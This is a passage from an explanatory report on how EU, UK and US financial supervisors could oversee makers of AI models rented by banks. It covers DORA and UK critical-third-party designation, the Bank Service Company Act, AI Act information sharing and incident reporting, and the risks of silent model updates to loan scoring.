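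The registers may not show how much banks depend on a model. Under the 2024 template, firms choose each service's type from a list that includes data analysis, software licences and several kinds of cloud service, but not AI models. If the example bank rents its model through a cloud vendor, its register might show only a cloud contract, much like that of a bank that stores its emails with the vendor. The template also covers subcontractors behind critical functions, so the model's maker could appear there if the bank regards it as a subcontractor.

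The ESAs assess the suppliers together with national supervisors and notify those they consider critical. Those suppliers can then submit a reasoned statement before the final decision (ESMA, *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers*, 2025). Suppliers the ESAs haven't chosen can also ask to be designated.

### What the lead overseer can do

Each critical supplier has a lead overseer, the European Supervisory Authority (ESA) whose sector accounts for the largest share of assets among the supplier's financial customers. For a supplier that mostly serves large banks, this would be the European Banking Authority. The examination teams include staff from both the ESAs and bank supervisors.

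The lead overseer can demand documents, interview staff, inspect premises and ask for reports on what the supplier has fixed. It can inspect premises outside the EU only if the supplier consents and the local authorities don't object, so an American model maker could keep inspectors out of its offices in California. But a bank may use a critical supplier from outside the EU only if the supplier sets up an EU subsidiary within twelve months of being designated critical.

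If the supplier withholds documents or obstructs an inspection, the lead overseer can impose a daily penalty of up to 1% of the supplier's average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months. A company with annual turnover of €36.5 billion averages €100 million a day, so it could owe up to €1 million a day, or roughly €180 million over six months.

These penalties don't apply to a supplier that cooperates with the examination and then ignores its conclusions. The lead overseer can only recommend changes. The supplier has 60 days to accept the recommendations or explain why it won't, and if the explanation is inadequate, the lead overseer can make the refusal public. As a last resort, a bank's supervisor can order the bank to suspend the service or end the contract. DORA gives this last power to the financial firms' own supervisors (the ECB for the euro area's largest banks), although Morgan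 Lewis attributes it to the ESAs.

If the ECB, as a last resort, made the example bank stop using the model, it would hurt the bank as well as the model's maker. The bank would have to replace its loan scoring, fraud sorting and chatbot at once, so the ECB would have good reason to hesitate, and the maker would know that.

### The 19 suppliers on the EU's first list

The ESAs published their first list on 18 November 2025. Its 19 names, reproduced by PwC Legal, include four large cloud vendors (Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle), data centre operators such as Equinix, telecoms companies such as Orange and Deutsche Telekom, consultancies such as Accenture, and suppliers of financial data and software such as Bloomberg and FIS.

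Several of these companies sell access to general-purpose models through their cloud services, such as Anthropic's Claude models on Amazon's cloud and OpenAI's models on Microsoft's. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also train their own models, but the ESAs designated the subsidiaries that sell cloud services in Europe. For IBM, the ESAs designated the parent company, which trains its own general-purpose models, called Granite. That makes IBM the closest thing on the list to a designated model maker, though it also has a much wider business running and supporting banks' computer systems.

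Morgan Lewis observed that some suppliers missing from the list could arguably meet the criteria, and mentioned an outage on the day the list was published. A fault at Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company that isn't on the list, made ChatGPT and many other services unavailable. The ESAs update the list every year, so they could add a model maker without a change in the law.

### How the UK regime works

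The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for risks to the whole financial system, has monitored financial firms' dependence on outside suppliers since 2017. In 2021 it concluded that this dependence could increase risks to financial stability unless regulators oversaw the suppliers directly (HM Treasury, 2024). Parliament provided for this oversight in the Financial Services and Markets Act 2023. The regulators' rules took effect in January 2025, and the first suppliers were designated for oversight in July 2026.

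The Treasury, not the regulators, decides which suppliers to designate. It can designate a supplier only if a failure or disruption in the supplier's services could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it. The Treasury considers how important the services are to financial firms and how many firms use them.

According to Linklaters' *UK lays out six-month process to choose critical third parties*, designating a critical third party takes around six months and usually begins with a recommendation from one of the financial regulators. If the Treasury sees merit in the recommendation, it writes to the supplier, and the letter starts a three-month period of engagement. The Treasury then designates the supplier through regulations. So even if the regulators recommended a model maker today, their oversight would probably not begin before the summer of 2027.

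The Treasury designated the European or British subsidiaries of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle as critical third parties from 13 July 2026. On 17 November it added Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge, Form3 and BlackRock, whose Aladdin software many investment firms use (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). None of the nine mainly makes AI models. The Treasury expects the total to remain small.

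According to Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the Critical Third Parties regime* (2026), the Treasury Committee called for designations of AI and cloud providers in its January report. It welcomed the first four designations but said the government might also have to designate specific AI firms as financial firms use more AI.

### What British regulators can demand

The Bank of England, the PRA and the FCA jointly oversee the designated suppliers. Their rules set eight requirements covering governance, risk management, supply chains, cybersecurity, change management, mapping of the resources behind each service, incident response, and orderly termination. A supplier must assess itself against the rules every year, test how it would cope with severe disruption, and report serious incidents to the regulators and the firms that use the service.

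The regulators can demand information and appoint investigators. They can also ask for a section 166 report, a type of independent expert review that financial firms already know well (Claims Journal, 2024). If a supplier breaks the rules, they can order it to act, criticise it publicly, attach conditions to its services, or prohibit it from serving financial firms. The regime does not let them issue fines, so apart from specific orders, they have few options between publicly criticising a model maker and imposing a ban that would hurt its customers.

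Designation as a critical third party doesn't make a supplier a regulated firm in the way a bank is. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) states that oversight is "limited to the resilience of the services" that suppliers provide to UK financial firms. HM Treasury's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* adds that oversight covers only systemic services to the financial sector, not a company's wider operations.

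Who pays for the oversight is still undecided. The regulators are consulting until 19 January 2027 on how to recover their costs, according to Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026).

### The American law on work done for banks

Congress passed the Bank Service Company Act when banks were beginning to hire outside companies to sort cheques and keep accounts by computer. Under the Act, if a bank has someone else perform certain services, its federal regulator may regulate and examine that work to the same extent as if the bank did it on its own premises. The bank must notify the regulator of the arrangement within 30 days.

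No minister or agency has to declare a supplier critical before the agencies can examine it. The Act applies to small companies that work for one bank and large ones that work for thousands. In practice, the agencies concentrate on suppliers that serve many banks. The FFIEC, the council through which the agencies coordinate, states in its *Administrative Guidelines* (2012) that they examine these suppliers jointly and can't charge them for the examination. In April 2019, examiners from the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond visited an Amazon data centre in Virginia, so the agencies already treat cloud computing as something they may examine.

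Examinations can also lead to action when a company's computers work but the service it provides is faulty. The agencies examined Lender Processing Services, which prepared foreclosure documents for banks, and in April 2011 reached a consent order with it over improperly signed paperwork.

The Act doesn't list penalties for an independent supplier that turns examiners away, though it gives the agencies their full enforcement powers over companies that banks own and set up to serve them. The agencies can take enforcement action directly against an outside contractor if it knowingly or recklessly takes part in a bank's serious misconduct. Otherwise, their most practical step is to tell the bank that it shouldn't rely on a supplier that won't admit examiners. This is effective against a company that depends on its bank customers, but a model maker that earns most of its revenue elsewhere could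 stop serving banks.

### Does an API call count as a service for the bank?

The Act's list of services includes "clerical, bookkeeping, accounting, statistical, or similar functions", as well as activities that the Federal Reserve considers closely related to banking, such as processing financial data. It doesn't mention models, so whether supervisors can examine the company that makes the model depends on which company performs which services for the bank.

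The maker arguably performs a covered service. The example bank sends an applicant's payslips to the maker's servers, which return an estimate of how likely the applicant is to repay. An outside company that did the same with a conventional scorecard would be performing a statistical function, and the method of calculation shouldn't change that.

API access for loan scoring seems closer to data processing than to the sale of software, because the maker runs the model and handles the bank's data with every request. A spreadsheet customer runs the software on its own computer. A court might still disagree. The maker could argue that the bank does the scoring and that it provides only a general tool, which other customers use to write code or translate menus. It could add that it may not know when a request concerns a loan.

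The answer depends on how the bank runs the model. If the bank downloads the weights and runs the model itself, the maker performs no service for the bank, and the Act gives examiners no authority over the maker. If the bank uses the model through a cloud vendor, the vendor performs the service, so examiners could examine the vendor. They would have difficulty extending the examination to a maker that has no contract with the bank and never receives its data.

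The CFPB has a similar power to examine suppliers of the large banks it supervises. The power covers companies that provide a material service in connection with a consumer financial product, but excludes support services of the kind sold to businesses in general. The maker of a finished credit-scoring tool would clearly be covered, but the maker of a general-purpose model could invoke the exclusion.

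### What the September documents on suppliers would change

On 11 September 2026, the American agencies issued two documents. According to the OCC's list of bulletins, one is proposed guidance on how banks should manage the risks of all their suppliers. The other is a statement on the supervision of core providers, the companies that run a small bank's main records of deposits, loans and payments.

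The proposed guidance advises banks on managing suppliers and wouldn't give examiners any new power over a model maker. It would replace 2023 guidance that the agencies now consider too detailed. Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026) expects a greater focus on material financial risks and violations of law, with banks still liable for what suppliers do on their behalf. The guidance wouldn't bind anyone, and comments close on 16 December, as Newsroom America's *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026) reported.

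The statement on core providers concerns the suppliers themselves. Small banks often can't negotiate with these companies or easily leave them. *Community Banks’ Biggest Third-Party Risk Is the Vendor They Can’t Replace* (PYMNTS, 2026) described this dependence as a risk in itself. *Regulators propose new guidance on core providers* (Campbell, 2026) reported that regulators want more oversight of core providers because these companies sometimes tell banks little and can disrupt banks' checks on suppliers. Campbell called the document a proposed rule, but the Federal Reserve announced it as a statement, which can direct examiners' attention but can't extend the Act.

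In November 2025, the OCC's *Request for Information Regarding Community Banks' Engagement With Core Service Providers* also asked about other essential suppliers. It reminded those companies that the agency may examine certain services as if the bank performed them itself, according to Hudson Cook's *OCC Requests Feedback on Community Banks' Engagement*. The American Bankers Association then recommended that regulators examine a wider range of suppliers, the ABA Banking Journal reported. This would help banks, which are already responsible for these suppliers, because examiners can get answers that a small bank can't.

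The complaints about core providers apply equally to model makers, which also disclose little and whose customers also have limited bargaining power. But a maker isn't a core provider, because it doesn't keep the bank's accounts, and the statement is about community banks, so it wouldn't help the large bank in the example. The statement would affect models indirectly. If a core provider added a rented language model to the loan software it sells to hundreds of small banks, examiners at the core provider could ask how it had chosen and tested the model. The core provider would still be a customer of the maker, though one with more staff and influence than a small bank.

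### What an overseer could ask about the model itself

The table shows which questions supervisors could ask under each law if EU and UK authorities had designated the maker of the example bank's model and the American agencies treated its API as a covered service. The lower rows are interpretations, because lawmakers wrote DORA and the UK regime mainly for outages and cyberattacks, and the American Act predates these technologies.

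| Question to the maker | DORA | UK regime | Bank Service Company Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| How quickly can you restore the model after an outage? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| How do you protect the weights and banks' data? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| How much notice do banks get before you retire a version? | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Why does the new version score the same applicants lower? | Arguably, as a matter of service quality | Only if the change threatens the resilience of the service | Probably |
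| Does the model mark down part-time workers? | No clear basis | No clear basis | Possibly |

All three could help most with version changes. The lead overseer under DORA can make recommendations on how a supplier rolls out updates, and the British rules require suppliers to manage changes systematically. An overseer could ask how the maker tests a new version, whether banks can use the old and new versions side by side, and for how long. It could recommend that the maker keep each dated version available for a year after announcing its replacement, which would give the example bank time to compare the two before switching.

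An overseer would find it harder to examine whether the model's loan scores are right. DORA requires the lead overseer to assess how a supplier ensures the quality, security and availability of its services. The overseer could read "quality" to include a sudden drop in how well the model predicts repayment. But technology examiners usually judge quality against what the supplier promised, and makers generally promise that the service will be available, not that its answers will be correct. The maker has also never promised to score loans, so it could reasonably refer the overseer to the bank, which has the repayment records.

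The British duty to report incidents has the same limit. It covers events that seriously disrupt a service or compromise the firms' data or other assets. When the new version scored everyone three points lower, the service answered every request on time and no data leaked. Thousands of people across several banks might lose a loan without the maker having to report anything.

Bias is even further from the purpose of DORA and the UK regime. A model that consistently marks down part-time workers can still be resilient, because it can recover from a cyberattack. An overseer might raise bias indirectly by asking about the maker's general testing procedures, but would have no standard of fairness for judging the answer.

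The American Act goes further on paper because it isn't limited to resilience. An examiner may look at the supplier's work as if the bank had done it, and so could apply Regulation B's rule on part-time income. But the examiner is also bound by the limits of bank examination. The OCC, for example, has ended its checks for disparate impact, and its November framework is about how banks use AI rather than how makers train it. The Act covers the performance of a service, and the maker chose its training data long before the bank sent its first application, so the maker could argue that training isn't part of the service.

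### Does overseeing the cloud company reach the model?

If the example bank uses the model through a designated cloud vendor, the model runs on computers that an authority already oversees. The authority can ask the vendor whether it has enough capacity, who can see the bank's requests, how it protects its copy of the weights, and how it tells customers that a version will be retired. It can also examine the filters that the vendor puts in front of the model. These checks cover many of the problems that could arise between the bank and the model.

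A vendor that resells another company's model has a working copy, but its records don't cover how the model came to judge applicants as it does. The vendor may have test results and a contract with the maker, and the overseer could ask for both. Under DORA, the lead overseer can make recommendations on a critical supplier's subcontracting, and the British rules require suppliers to manage risks in their supply chains. An overseer could therefore ask what the vendor would do if the maker withdrew the model. But the maker would have no duty to answer the overseer, because it isn't the designated company.

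The British regime also limits regulators to overseeing a supplier's systemic services, and the vendor sells hundreds of services. Storage and computing power are clearly systemic, since many banks would stop working without them. A language model service might not be, as long as most banks use it to summarise documents. It could become systemic once enough banks depend on it for lending or payments.

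When one company group both trains the model and runs the cloud service, the overseer is closer to the people who can explain the model. Google's engineers could explain a change in Gemini, and Google Cloud is on both the EU and British lists. The legal difficulty is that the designated company is the cloud subsidiary, while another part of the group trains the model. A cooperative group would probably pass the overseer's questions on, but if the group answered only for the cloud service, the overseer would have to show that the model's training affected the resilience of that service.

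### Inspecting a maker that nobody has designated

Bank supervisors can also reach a model maker through the bank's contract. Under DORA, a contract for an ICT service that supports a critical or important function must let the bank and its supervisor inspect and audit the supplier. The regulation that made the ECB a supervisor also lets it request information from companies that banks have outsourced work to, and inspect their premises. British supervisors expect similar inspection rights in banks' important outsourcing contracts.

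The ECB could therefore question a model maker that rents its model directly to a large bank, even though the ESAs haven't designated the company. One advantage over designation is that the ECB acts as the bank's supervisor, so it can ask about anything relevant to the bank's soundness, including whether the scores predict repayment, and not only about resilience.

The ECB's right to inspect a model's maker depends on the bank having a contract with the maker, and it covers only the service under that contract. A maker could show the ECB how it handles the bank's requests but decline to discuss training data that it used for all customers. The ECB would also have to repeat the inspection for each bank, since inspecting the maker on behalf of one bank gives it no general authority over the maker. If the example bank rents the model through a cloud vendor, the inspection rights in its contract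 apply to the vendor.

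## Who gets to see information about the model?

Suppose the maker of the example bank's model releases a new version in spring 2028, the loan scores fall by three points, and BaFin wants to know why. The maker has the training records and its test results, while the bank has its prompt, threshold and records of who repaid. The AI Office can demand technical documentation from the maker, and the ECB may already have inspected how the bank controls its models. BaFin could use information from all four, but different rules govern what each may or must hand over.

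Companies share information because a law or contract requires it. An authority that holds confidential information usually needs an information gateway, a legal provision that lets it pass the information to another authority.

### From the maker to the bank

Article 53(1)(b) of the AI Act requires makers to give documentation to companies building on their models. An annex sets the minimum content, which includes the tasks the model is meant for, the acceptable-use policy, the size and format of inputs, and the type and origin of the training data. The maker can still protect its trade secrets. Makers that signed the Code of Practice also promise that if a company needs more information to understand the model or comply with the Act, they will answer its request within 14 days, except in exceptional circumstances.

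The documentation that makers prepare for the AI Office is more detailed than the bank's version, which doesn't have to describe the training process, the main design choices or any methods for detecting biases in the data. A bank that suspects the model of marking down part-time workers will learn roughly what kind of text the maker trained it on, but not necessarily whether the maker looked for such a bias.

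Makers of open-source models don't have to give companies this documentation unless the model has systemic risk. A bank that downloads such a model can test it freely but has to rely on whatever documentation the maker chose to publish. A bank that buys a finished scoring tool isn't entitled to the documentation either, because it was the software company that built on the model.

From December 2027, Article 25 adds stronger duties for high-risk systems. Under Article 25(2), as the European Parliament and Council rewrote it in the Omnibus, the original provider of an AI system must help a bank that turns it into a high-risk one, including by sharing the system's known failure modes. These would interest the bank most, but a provider that never tried its system on loan applications won't know how it fails at them. A provider that has clearly ruled out high-risk uses doesn't owe this help.

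Article 25(2) concerns existing AI systems, so it fits a bank that adapts a ready-made chat assistant. The example bank builds directly on a model, so it would rely more on the written agreement with its supplier that Article 25(4) requires. That agreement must give the bank what it needs to comply fully with the Act. Since the Omnibus, Article 25(4) explicitly mentions AI models, and it has no exception for suppliers that rule out high-risk uses. But a bank that ignored a maker's ban on credit scoring would be in a weak position to demand an agreement, and would probably have to find another maker.

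The new fines for breaking either paragraph, of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, may give BaFin unexpected power over model makers. Only the Commission can enforce Article 53, but Article 25 is one of the rules on high-risk systems, which national authorities enforce. On that reading, BaFin could fine a maker that supplied a model for credit scoring and refused to sign an agreement. It is less clear what happens if the bank rents the model through a cloud vendor. The vendor supplies the model and has the contract with the bank, but it can promise only the information that the maker has given it.

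### From the AI Office to a national authority

Makers must keep their full technical documentation ready for the AI Office and national authorities. Under the Code of Practice, however, a national authority can get it only through the AI Office, and only if it strictly needs the information for its work under the Act.

Article 75(3) sets out a procedure for this, and ai-act-law.eu's *Market surveillance and control of AI systems and mutual assistance* reproduces the amended version. If BaFin investigates the example bank's scoring tool, it must first make all appropriate efforts to get the information about the model, which in practice means asking the bank and then the maker. If it still can't finish the investigation without that information, it can send the AI Office a reasoned request. The AI Office must then supply what it considers relevant to whether the tool complies, without delay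 and within 30 days at most.

Thirty days is quick for such an investigation, but the earlier stage has no time limit. A maker that answers every letter incompletely could delay BaFin for months before it was clear that BaFin had tried hard enough. The AI Office also decides what is relevant, so if BaFin asked for all the maker's bias tests, it might get only a summary of those the AI Office thought had a bearing on lending.

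The procedure covers only high-risk systems, so nobody could use it to investigate the bank's fraud queue or its investment chatbot. Only market surveillance authorities can use it, so the ECB would have to rely on its own powers over a bank and its suppliers to find out why the bank's loan scores have become less accurate.

The Act requires authorities to share information more widely when the problem is a general-purpose system that staff can use directly for a high-risk purpose, such as a chat assistant that can assess loan applicants. If a market surveillance authority has sufficient reason to think such a system breaks the rules, it must evaluate the system with the AI Office and inform the AI Board and the other market surveillance authorities. If BaFin suspected a system, the Italian and Irish authorities would therefore hear about it before their own banks had reported anything.

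BaFin would learn less if the bank had bought its scoring tool from the model's maker, because the AI Office would then supervise the tool. The AI Office would tell Germany's contact point whether it was opening proceedings, and later about major developments and the outcome, but "without disclosing any confidential information". BaFin might therefore know that the AI Office was investigating the tool, but not see test results that could help it judge whether the bank's staff should have noticed the fault.

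### Information can go to the ECB but not back

Bank supervisors work under strict professional secrecy because news of weak controls can frighten depositors, and because banks are more open with inspectors who keep what they learn confidential. Under EU banking law, supervisors may generally disclose confidential information only in summary or aggregate form that doesn't identify any bank, unless a specific legal exception or criminal law allows more.

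Article 74(7) of the AI Act provides for information to pass one way, to the ECB. Market surveillance authorities that supervise banks in the euro area's system of banking supervision should report to the ECB, without delay, anything they find that may interest it as a prudential supervisor. If BaFin discovered that the example bank's tool was approving people who couldn't repay, it should tell the ECB.

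In its March 2026 opinion on the Omnibus, the ECB explained why it can't share its own confidential supervisory information with market surveillance authorities. It may do so only where EU law explicitly allows it, and it found no sufficient basis in Article 74 or in Article 78, the Act's confidentiality rule. Article 78 doesn't name the ECB among the authorities that may exchange information. As a result, the ECB said, market surveillance authorities have to repeat investigations, and banks have to answer the same questions again. Article 78 does let the Commission and member states share confidential information with regulators outside the EU that have agreed to protect it.

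National bank supervisors have a similar problem. Article 74(7) names only the ECB as a recipient, so it doesn't expressly allow a market surveillance authority to inform the national supervisor of a small bank. This matters little where one institution does both jobs and its staff can share information, though the ECB wanted a legal basis for that too. It would matter more in a country that moved AI supervision of banks to a separate body.

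The ECB proposed a two-way exchange of information in Article 74(7). Market surveillance authorities that supervise banks would have to report relevant findings ("shall report") to the ECB and to national bank supervisors, including those outside the euro area's supervisory system. The ECB and the national supervisors would be allowed, but not required, to share confidential information relevant to market surveillance ("may share"). For example, BaFin would have had to tell the ECB about a faulty scoring tool, but the ECB could have chosen whether to tell BaFin that nobody at the bank was accountable for it.

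The ECB wanted to limit sharing to what the other authority needed to know, subject to professional secrecy. It said it might share, for example, findings on a bank's risk management and governance of AI systems. It also wanted the law to make clear that information it received would not be used in its other role as a central bank.

The Omnibus cites the ECB's opinion in its opening lines but leaves Articles 74 and 78 unchanged, and its preamble doesn't explain why. The ECB therefore still has no gateway to market surveillance authorities under the AI Act.

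Secrecy binds the supervisor and its staff rather than the bank, so BaFin, as market surveillance authority, could order the bank to produce its own records on the scoring tool, including the work it did after an ECB inspection. But BaFin would have to know what to ask for. The ECB could also warn authorities, without naming anyone, that several banks had seen their loan scores shift after a model update. This would be useful as long as enough banks were involved to keep them anonymous.

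### A better gateway for fundamental-rights bodies

The Omnibus did create a two-way exchange between market surveillance authorities and the national bodies that enforce EU law on fundamental rights, which typically include equality bodies and data protection authorities. Under Article 77, these bodies can request any documentation that a market surveillance authority holds or has created under the AI Act, if they need it for their own work. If the authority doesn't have the documentation, it must request it from the provider or deployer where necessary. The new Article 77(1b) requires both sides to assist each other, including by exchanging information needed to enforce the AI Act or EU law on fundamental rights.

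Suppose the woman who works three days a week complains to Germany's equality body, and Germany has listed that body under Article 77. The body could get the scoring tool's technical documentation through BaFin and tell BaFin about similar complaints. It would also keep any power it already has to question the bank directly. The ECB can't use this route because it isn't a national authority and doesn't enforce fundamental-rights law.

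The Omnibus also added Article 75a(8), which lets authorities use the information that the AI Office collects with its new powers over AI systems "only for the purpose of this Regulation". Those powers cover systems such as a scoring tool that the model's maker sells. A company may cooperate more readily if it knows that its documents won't be used in an unrelated case.

The restriction, however, is hard to reconcile with Article 74(7), under which BaFin should report anything of potential interest to the ECB. If the AI Office gave BaFin test results showing that the tool underestimates the risk of older borrowers, the ECB would want to know whether the bank was holding too little capital. But checking the bank's capital is a purpose of banking law, not of the AI Act. BaFin could argue for sending the results or for withholding them, and a cautious official would probably send nothing until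 the Commission or a court had clarified the matter.

### Which faults the bank has to report

Authorities receive some information without opening an investigation. Banks already report major technology incidents under DORA, and the AI Act adds reports about high-risk systems.

| | AI Act, Article 73 | DORA, Article 19 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A serious incident; for banks' credit scoring, probably only breaches of fundamental-rights law | A major technology incident, judged by factors such as customers affected, downtime, data losses and cost |
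| Who reports | The system's provider, often the bank itself | The bank |
| Who receives the report | The market surveillance authority where the incident occurred | The national financial supervisor; reports from large euro-area banks also reach the ECB |
| Deadline for the first report | 15 days after becoming aware, or 2 days for a widespread infringement | 4 hours after classifying the incident as major, and at most 24 hours after becoming aware |
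| Where the information goes next | The European Commission and, where relevant, fundamental-rights bodies | The European Banking Authority and other authorities that need it |

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) at first seems to cover the example bank's problem. It lists a significant drop in accuracy among the malfunctions that can lead to a serious incident. One of its examples of indirect harm is a person who doesn't get a loan because a scoring system wrongly marked them as unreliable.

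Other parts of the draft narrow this considerably. A breach of fundamental-rights law counts only if it interferes significantly with those rights on a large scale, for example when a scoring system excludes people with names from a certain region. Article 73(9) also limits reporting for companies that have equivalent duties under other EU laws. The Commission treats DORA as equivalent, so for credit scoring it expects reports only about breaches of fundamental rights. Its example is a model that uses postcodes and rejects applicants from mainly minority neighbourhoods.

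DORA covers technology incidents that compromise the security of a bank's systems and harm its data or services. If the new version of the model scores everyone three points lower, the bank probably has nothing to report under DORA, because its systems keep running, nobody breaks in, and no data go missing. If the extra refusals fall evenly across the population, it has nothing to report under the AI Act either, even if it refuses loans to thousands of creditworthy people. It may have to report under the AI Act if the model gets worse at judging a protected group.

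Article 73 won't require reports on credit scoring before December 2027, when the high-risk label starts to apply. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) gives August 2026 because it predates the Omnibus. Tools that the bank launched before December 2027 and hasn't significantly changed since are exempt from this duty too.

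Renting the model also makes a serious incident harder to investigate. The provider must investigate, but until it has informed the authorities, it must not change the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The draft guidance mentions software updates as a possible example. The bank can leave its prompt and threshold alone, but it can't stop the maker from retiring the faulty version of the model. If that happened, BaFin could examine the rest of the tool but not the model version that caused the incident.

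### Would anyone notice that five banks had the same fault?

Suppose banks in Germany, Italy, Ireland, Spain and the Netherlands all score applicants with the same rented model, and an update makes it reject people from certain neighbourhoods. Each bank is the provider of its own scoring tool, so each reports the incident to its national authority. Each authority must notify the Commission immediately and take appropriate measures within seven days.

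The Commission, which includes the AI Office, would therefore receive all five reports and be well placed to connect them. But the draft guidance doesn't tell providers to name the general-purpose model behind their tool, so the reports could cover five differently named products from five banks. An official would have to notice the similarity and ask which model each bank used.

The Act has a faster procedure for widespread infringements, with a two-day deadline, but it suits this case badly. One definition of a widespread infringement requires the same operator to commit it in at least three member states, and this case involves five operators. The other covers harm to people in at least two member states besides the one where the act took place or the responsible company is based. The model's maker might recognise that its update meets this definition. But each bank sees only its own rejected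 customers, who mostly live in its own country, so it would have no reason to report within two days.

The maker might not find out either. Under the Act, a deployer that identifies a serious incident has to tell the system's provider, and under the draft guidance it should do so within 24 hours. The example bank is both deployer and provider, so Article 73 doesn't require it to tell anyone at the maker, though a bank that wanted a fix would have good reason to. Makers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents to the AI Office, but they can report only the ones they have heard about. The Commission has published a separate template for these reports, according to MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models*. The Code of Practice calls for these makers to give companies that build on their models a way to report problems.

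An outage would be much easier to recognise as one event. If the maker's service failed for a day, each of the five banks might have to file a DORA report within hours. The EBA would receive all five reports, and the ECB would receive those from the large banks. DORA's reporting form includes a question about whether an incident began at an outside supplier, and the European authorities have to consider whether the incident matters to supervisors in other countries. The Brussels Times reported Christine Lagarde as saying that AI is testing regulators' ability to monitor risks that build up across several institutions, but she was probably thinking of slower problems.

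A shared reporting portal wouldn't solve this. The Commission has proposed one for reports under several EU laws, including DORA and the GDPR. In its opinion on the proposal, the European Central Bank (2026) objected that banks would still have to prepare a separate report for each law, with its own categories and form. It asked lawmakers to leave DORA out, partly because a DORA report can set off crisis procedures and shouldn't pass through another system first. It also calculated that a single data breach in a system it runs jointly with the euro area's national central banks could produce up to 22 almost identical notifications. The AI Act isn't among the laws the ECB listed as part of the portal.

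### Links between AI authorities and financial authorities

The EBA planned to give input to the AI Office and take part in the AI Board's subgroup on financial services, according to Regulation Tomorrow. The subgroup lets officials discuss common problems and could help them agree on what a good scoring test looks like. But the EBA's plans don't include a formal agreement to exchange confidential information with the AI Office, and a discussion group can't replace the gateway that the ECB asked for.

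Financial authorities have gone further in sharing information with each other. On 12 January 2026, the three European Supervisory Authorities signed a memorandum of understanding on critical technology suppliers with the Bank of England, the PRA and the FCA. It mainly covers information exchange, coordinated supervision and operational resilience, according to a legal update on Mondaq. Its purpose is to reduce the risks of cyberattacks and web outages, as Insurance Journal's *UK Regulators Agree Deal to Coordinate With EU* (2026) reported. In August, the three European authorities called for a more consistent supervisory approach to the cyber risks of advanced AI models, according to Cyprus Mail's *EU watchdogs urge tougher AI cyber risk controls for financial sector* (2026).

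The memorandum could, for instance, help British regulators learn what their EU counterparts found at Amazon's cloud business. It doesn't help with companies that mainly make models, since neither side has designated one. That may change in the EU, where officials discussing DORA in Paris on 2 December 2026 indicated that they expected specialist AI developers to come under direct oversight, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). Supervisors of banks that use a model could then receive findings about its maker through DORA, though mostly on resilience.

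### How American and British authorities share

American bank regulators routinely exchange examination reports with each other and with state supervisors, but a bank may show examination findings to outsiders only under certain conditions. The findings are confidential supervisory information, which legally belongs to the agency. If an OCC examiner criticised how the example bank's model treated applicants, the bank would have to check those conditions before forwarding the criticism to the maker, even though only the maker could retrain the model.

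A bank can ask its regulator for the examination report on a technology supplier it has a contract with, but only if regulators have examined that supplier. One examination can therefore inform hundreds of banks.

A rule that took effect in 2022 also requires companies that perform services covered by the Bank Service Company Act to alert their bank customers when a computer-security incident seriously disrupts those services for four hours or more. The banks must notify their regulator of the most serious incidents within 36 hours. A model maker would have to alert banks only if its API counted as a covered service, and a drop in the quality of loan scores probably wouldn't count as a security incident.

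The Center for AI Standards and Innovation has no general duty to tell bank examiners what it learns from testing models. California's law on frontier models lets state officials pass reports of critical safety incidents to the federal government and other state agencies. Those reports concern catastrophic risks, so an examiner is unlikely to find anything in them about lending.

In Britain, it is a criminal offence for FCA or PRA staff to disclose confidential information they received in their work, unless those concerned consent or a legal exception, called a gateway, applies. Gateways let the FCA and the PRA share information about the banks they both supervise, and let a regulator disclose information when doing so helps it do its job. The FCA could therefore show the example bank's test results to the AI Security Institute to get technical advice. The Institute has less freedom to share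 information about the model with the FCA, because makers give it access voluntarily and it can pass on only what its agreements with them allow.

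## If the model itself fails, who answers for it?

When a rented model harms a customer, she can usually claim against the bank but hardly ever against the model's maker. Who would find the fault, and who could make the maker repair it, depends on the failure. An update could bias the example bank's loan scores against one group, or the model could miss the same kind of fraud at several banks. The chatbot could give bad investment advice, or the maker could withdraw the model overnight. The cases below are set in 2028, when the EU AI Act's rules on credit scoring apply, and assume that the bank launched its scoring tool that year, so the tool isn't exempt.

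A maker withdrew two models overnight in June 2026, but no bank appears to have publicly traced any of the other three failures to a rented model. That proves little, because examinations are confidential and incident-reporting rules don't cover most drops in a model's accuracy. Most of the evidence on those three failures comes from experiments.

### An update turns loan scores against one group

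Suppose the maker changes the model without telling anyone, and the tool starts giving lower scores to part-time workers, most of whom are women. The bank has not changed its prompt or threshold.

*LLM Code Smells* (2026), a catalogue of common mistakes in software built on language models, warns that the weights, standing instructions and safety filters can all change without notice unless the program calls a dated version. Two small experiments suggest that even a dated version may not always stay the same. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) describes an experiment run in May and again in June on the same dated version of GPT-4o. A strong effect found in May was absent from all eight June runs, and the paper considers a silent update the only plausible explanation. In *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a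 database function that passed every test one day, but the version it wrote the next day failed a security test. That could have been chance, since a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. Neither experiment involved lending.

Updates that makers announce can also do damage. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) compared three versions of GPT-4o and three of Llama 3 on the same prompts. Most changes were tiny or for the better, but results got worse in 22.9% of cases. Large drops were almost twice as common for things the old version had done even though the prompt didn't ask for them. The example bank's prompt probably asks for an estimate of repayment and doesn't mention part-time income, so a new version could stop treating that income fairly.

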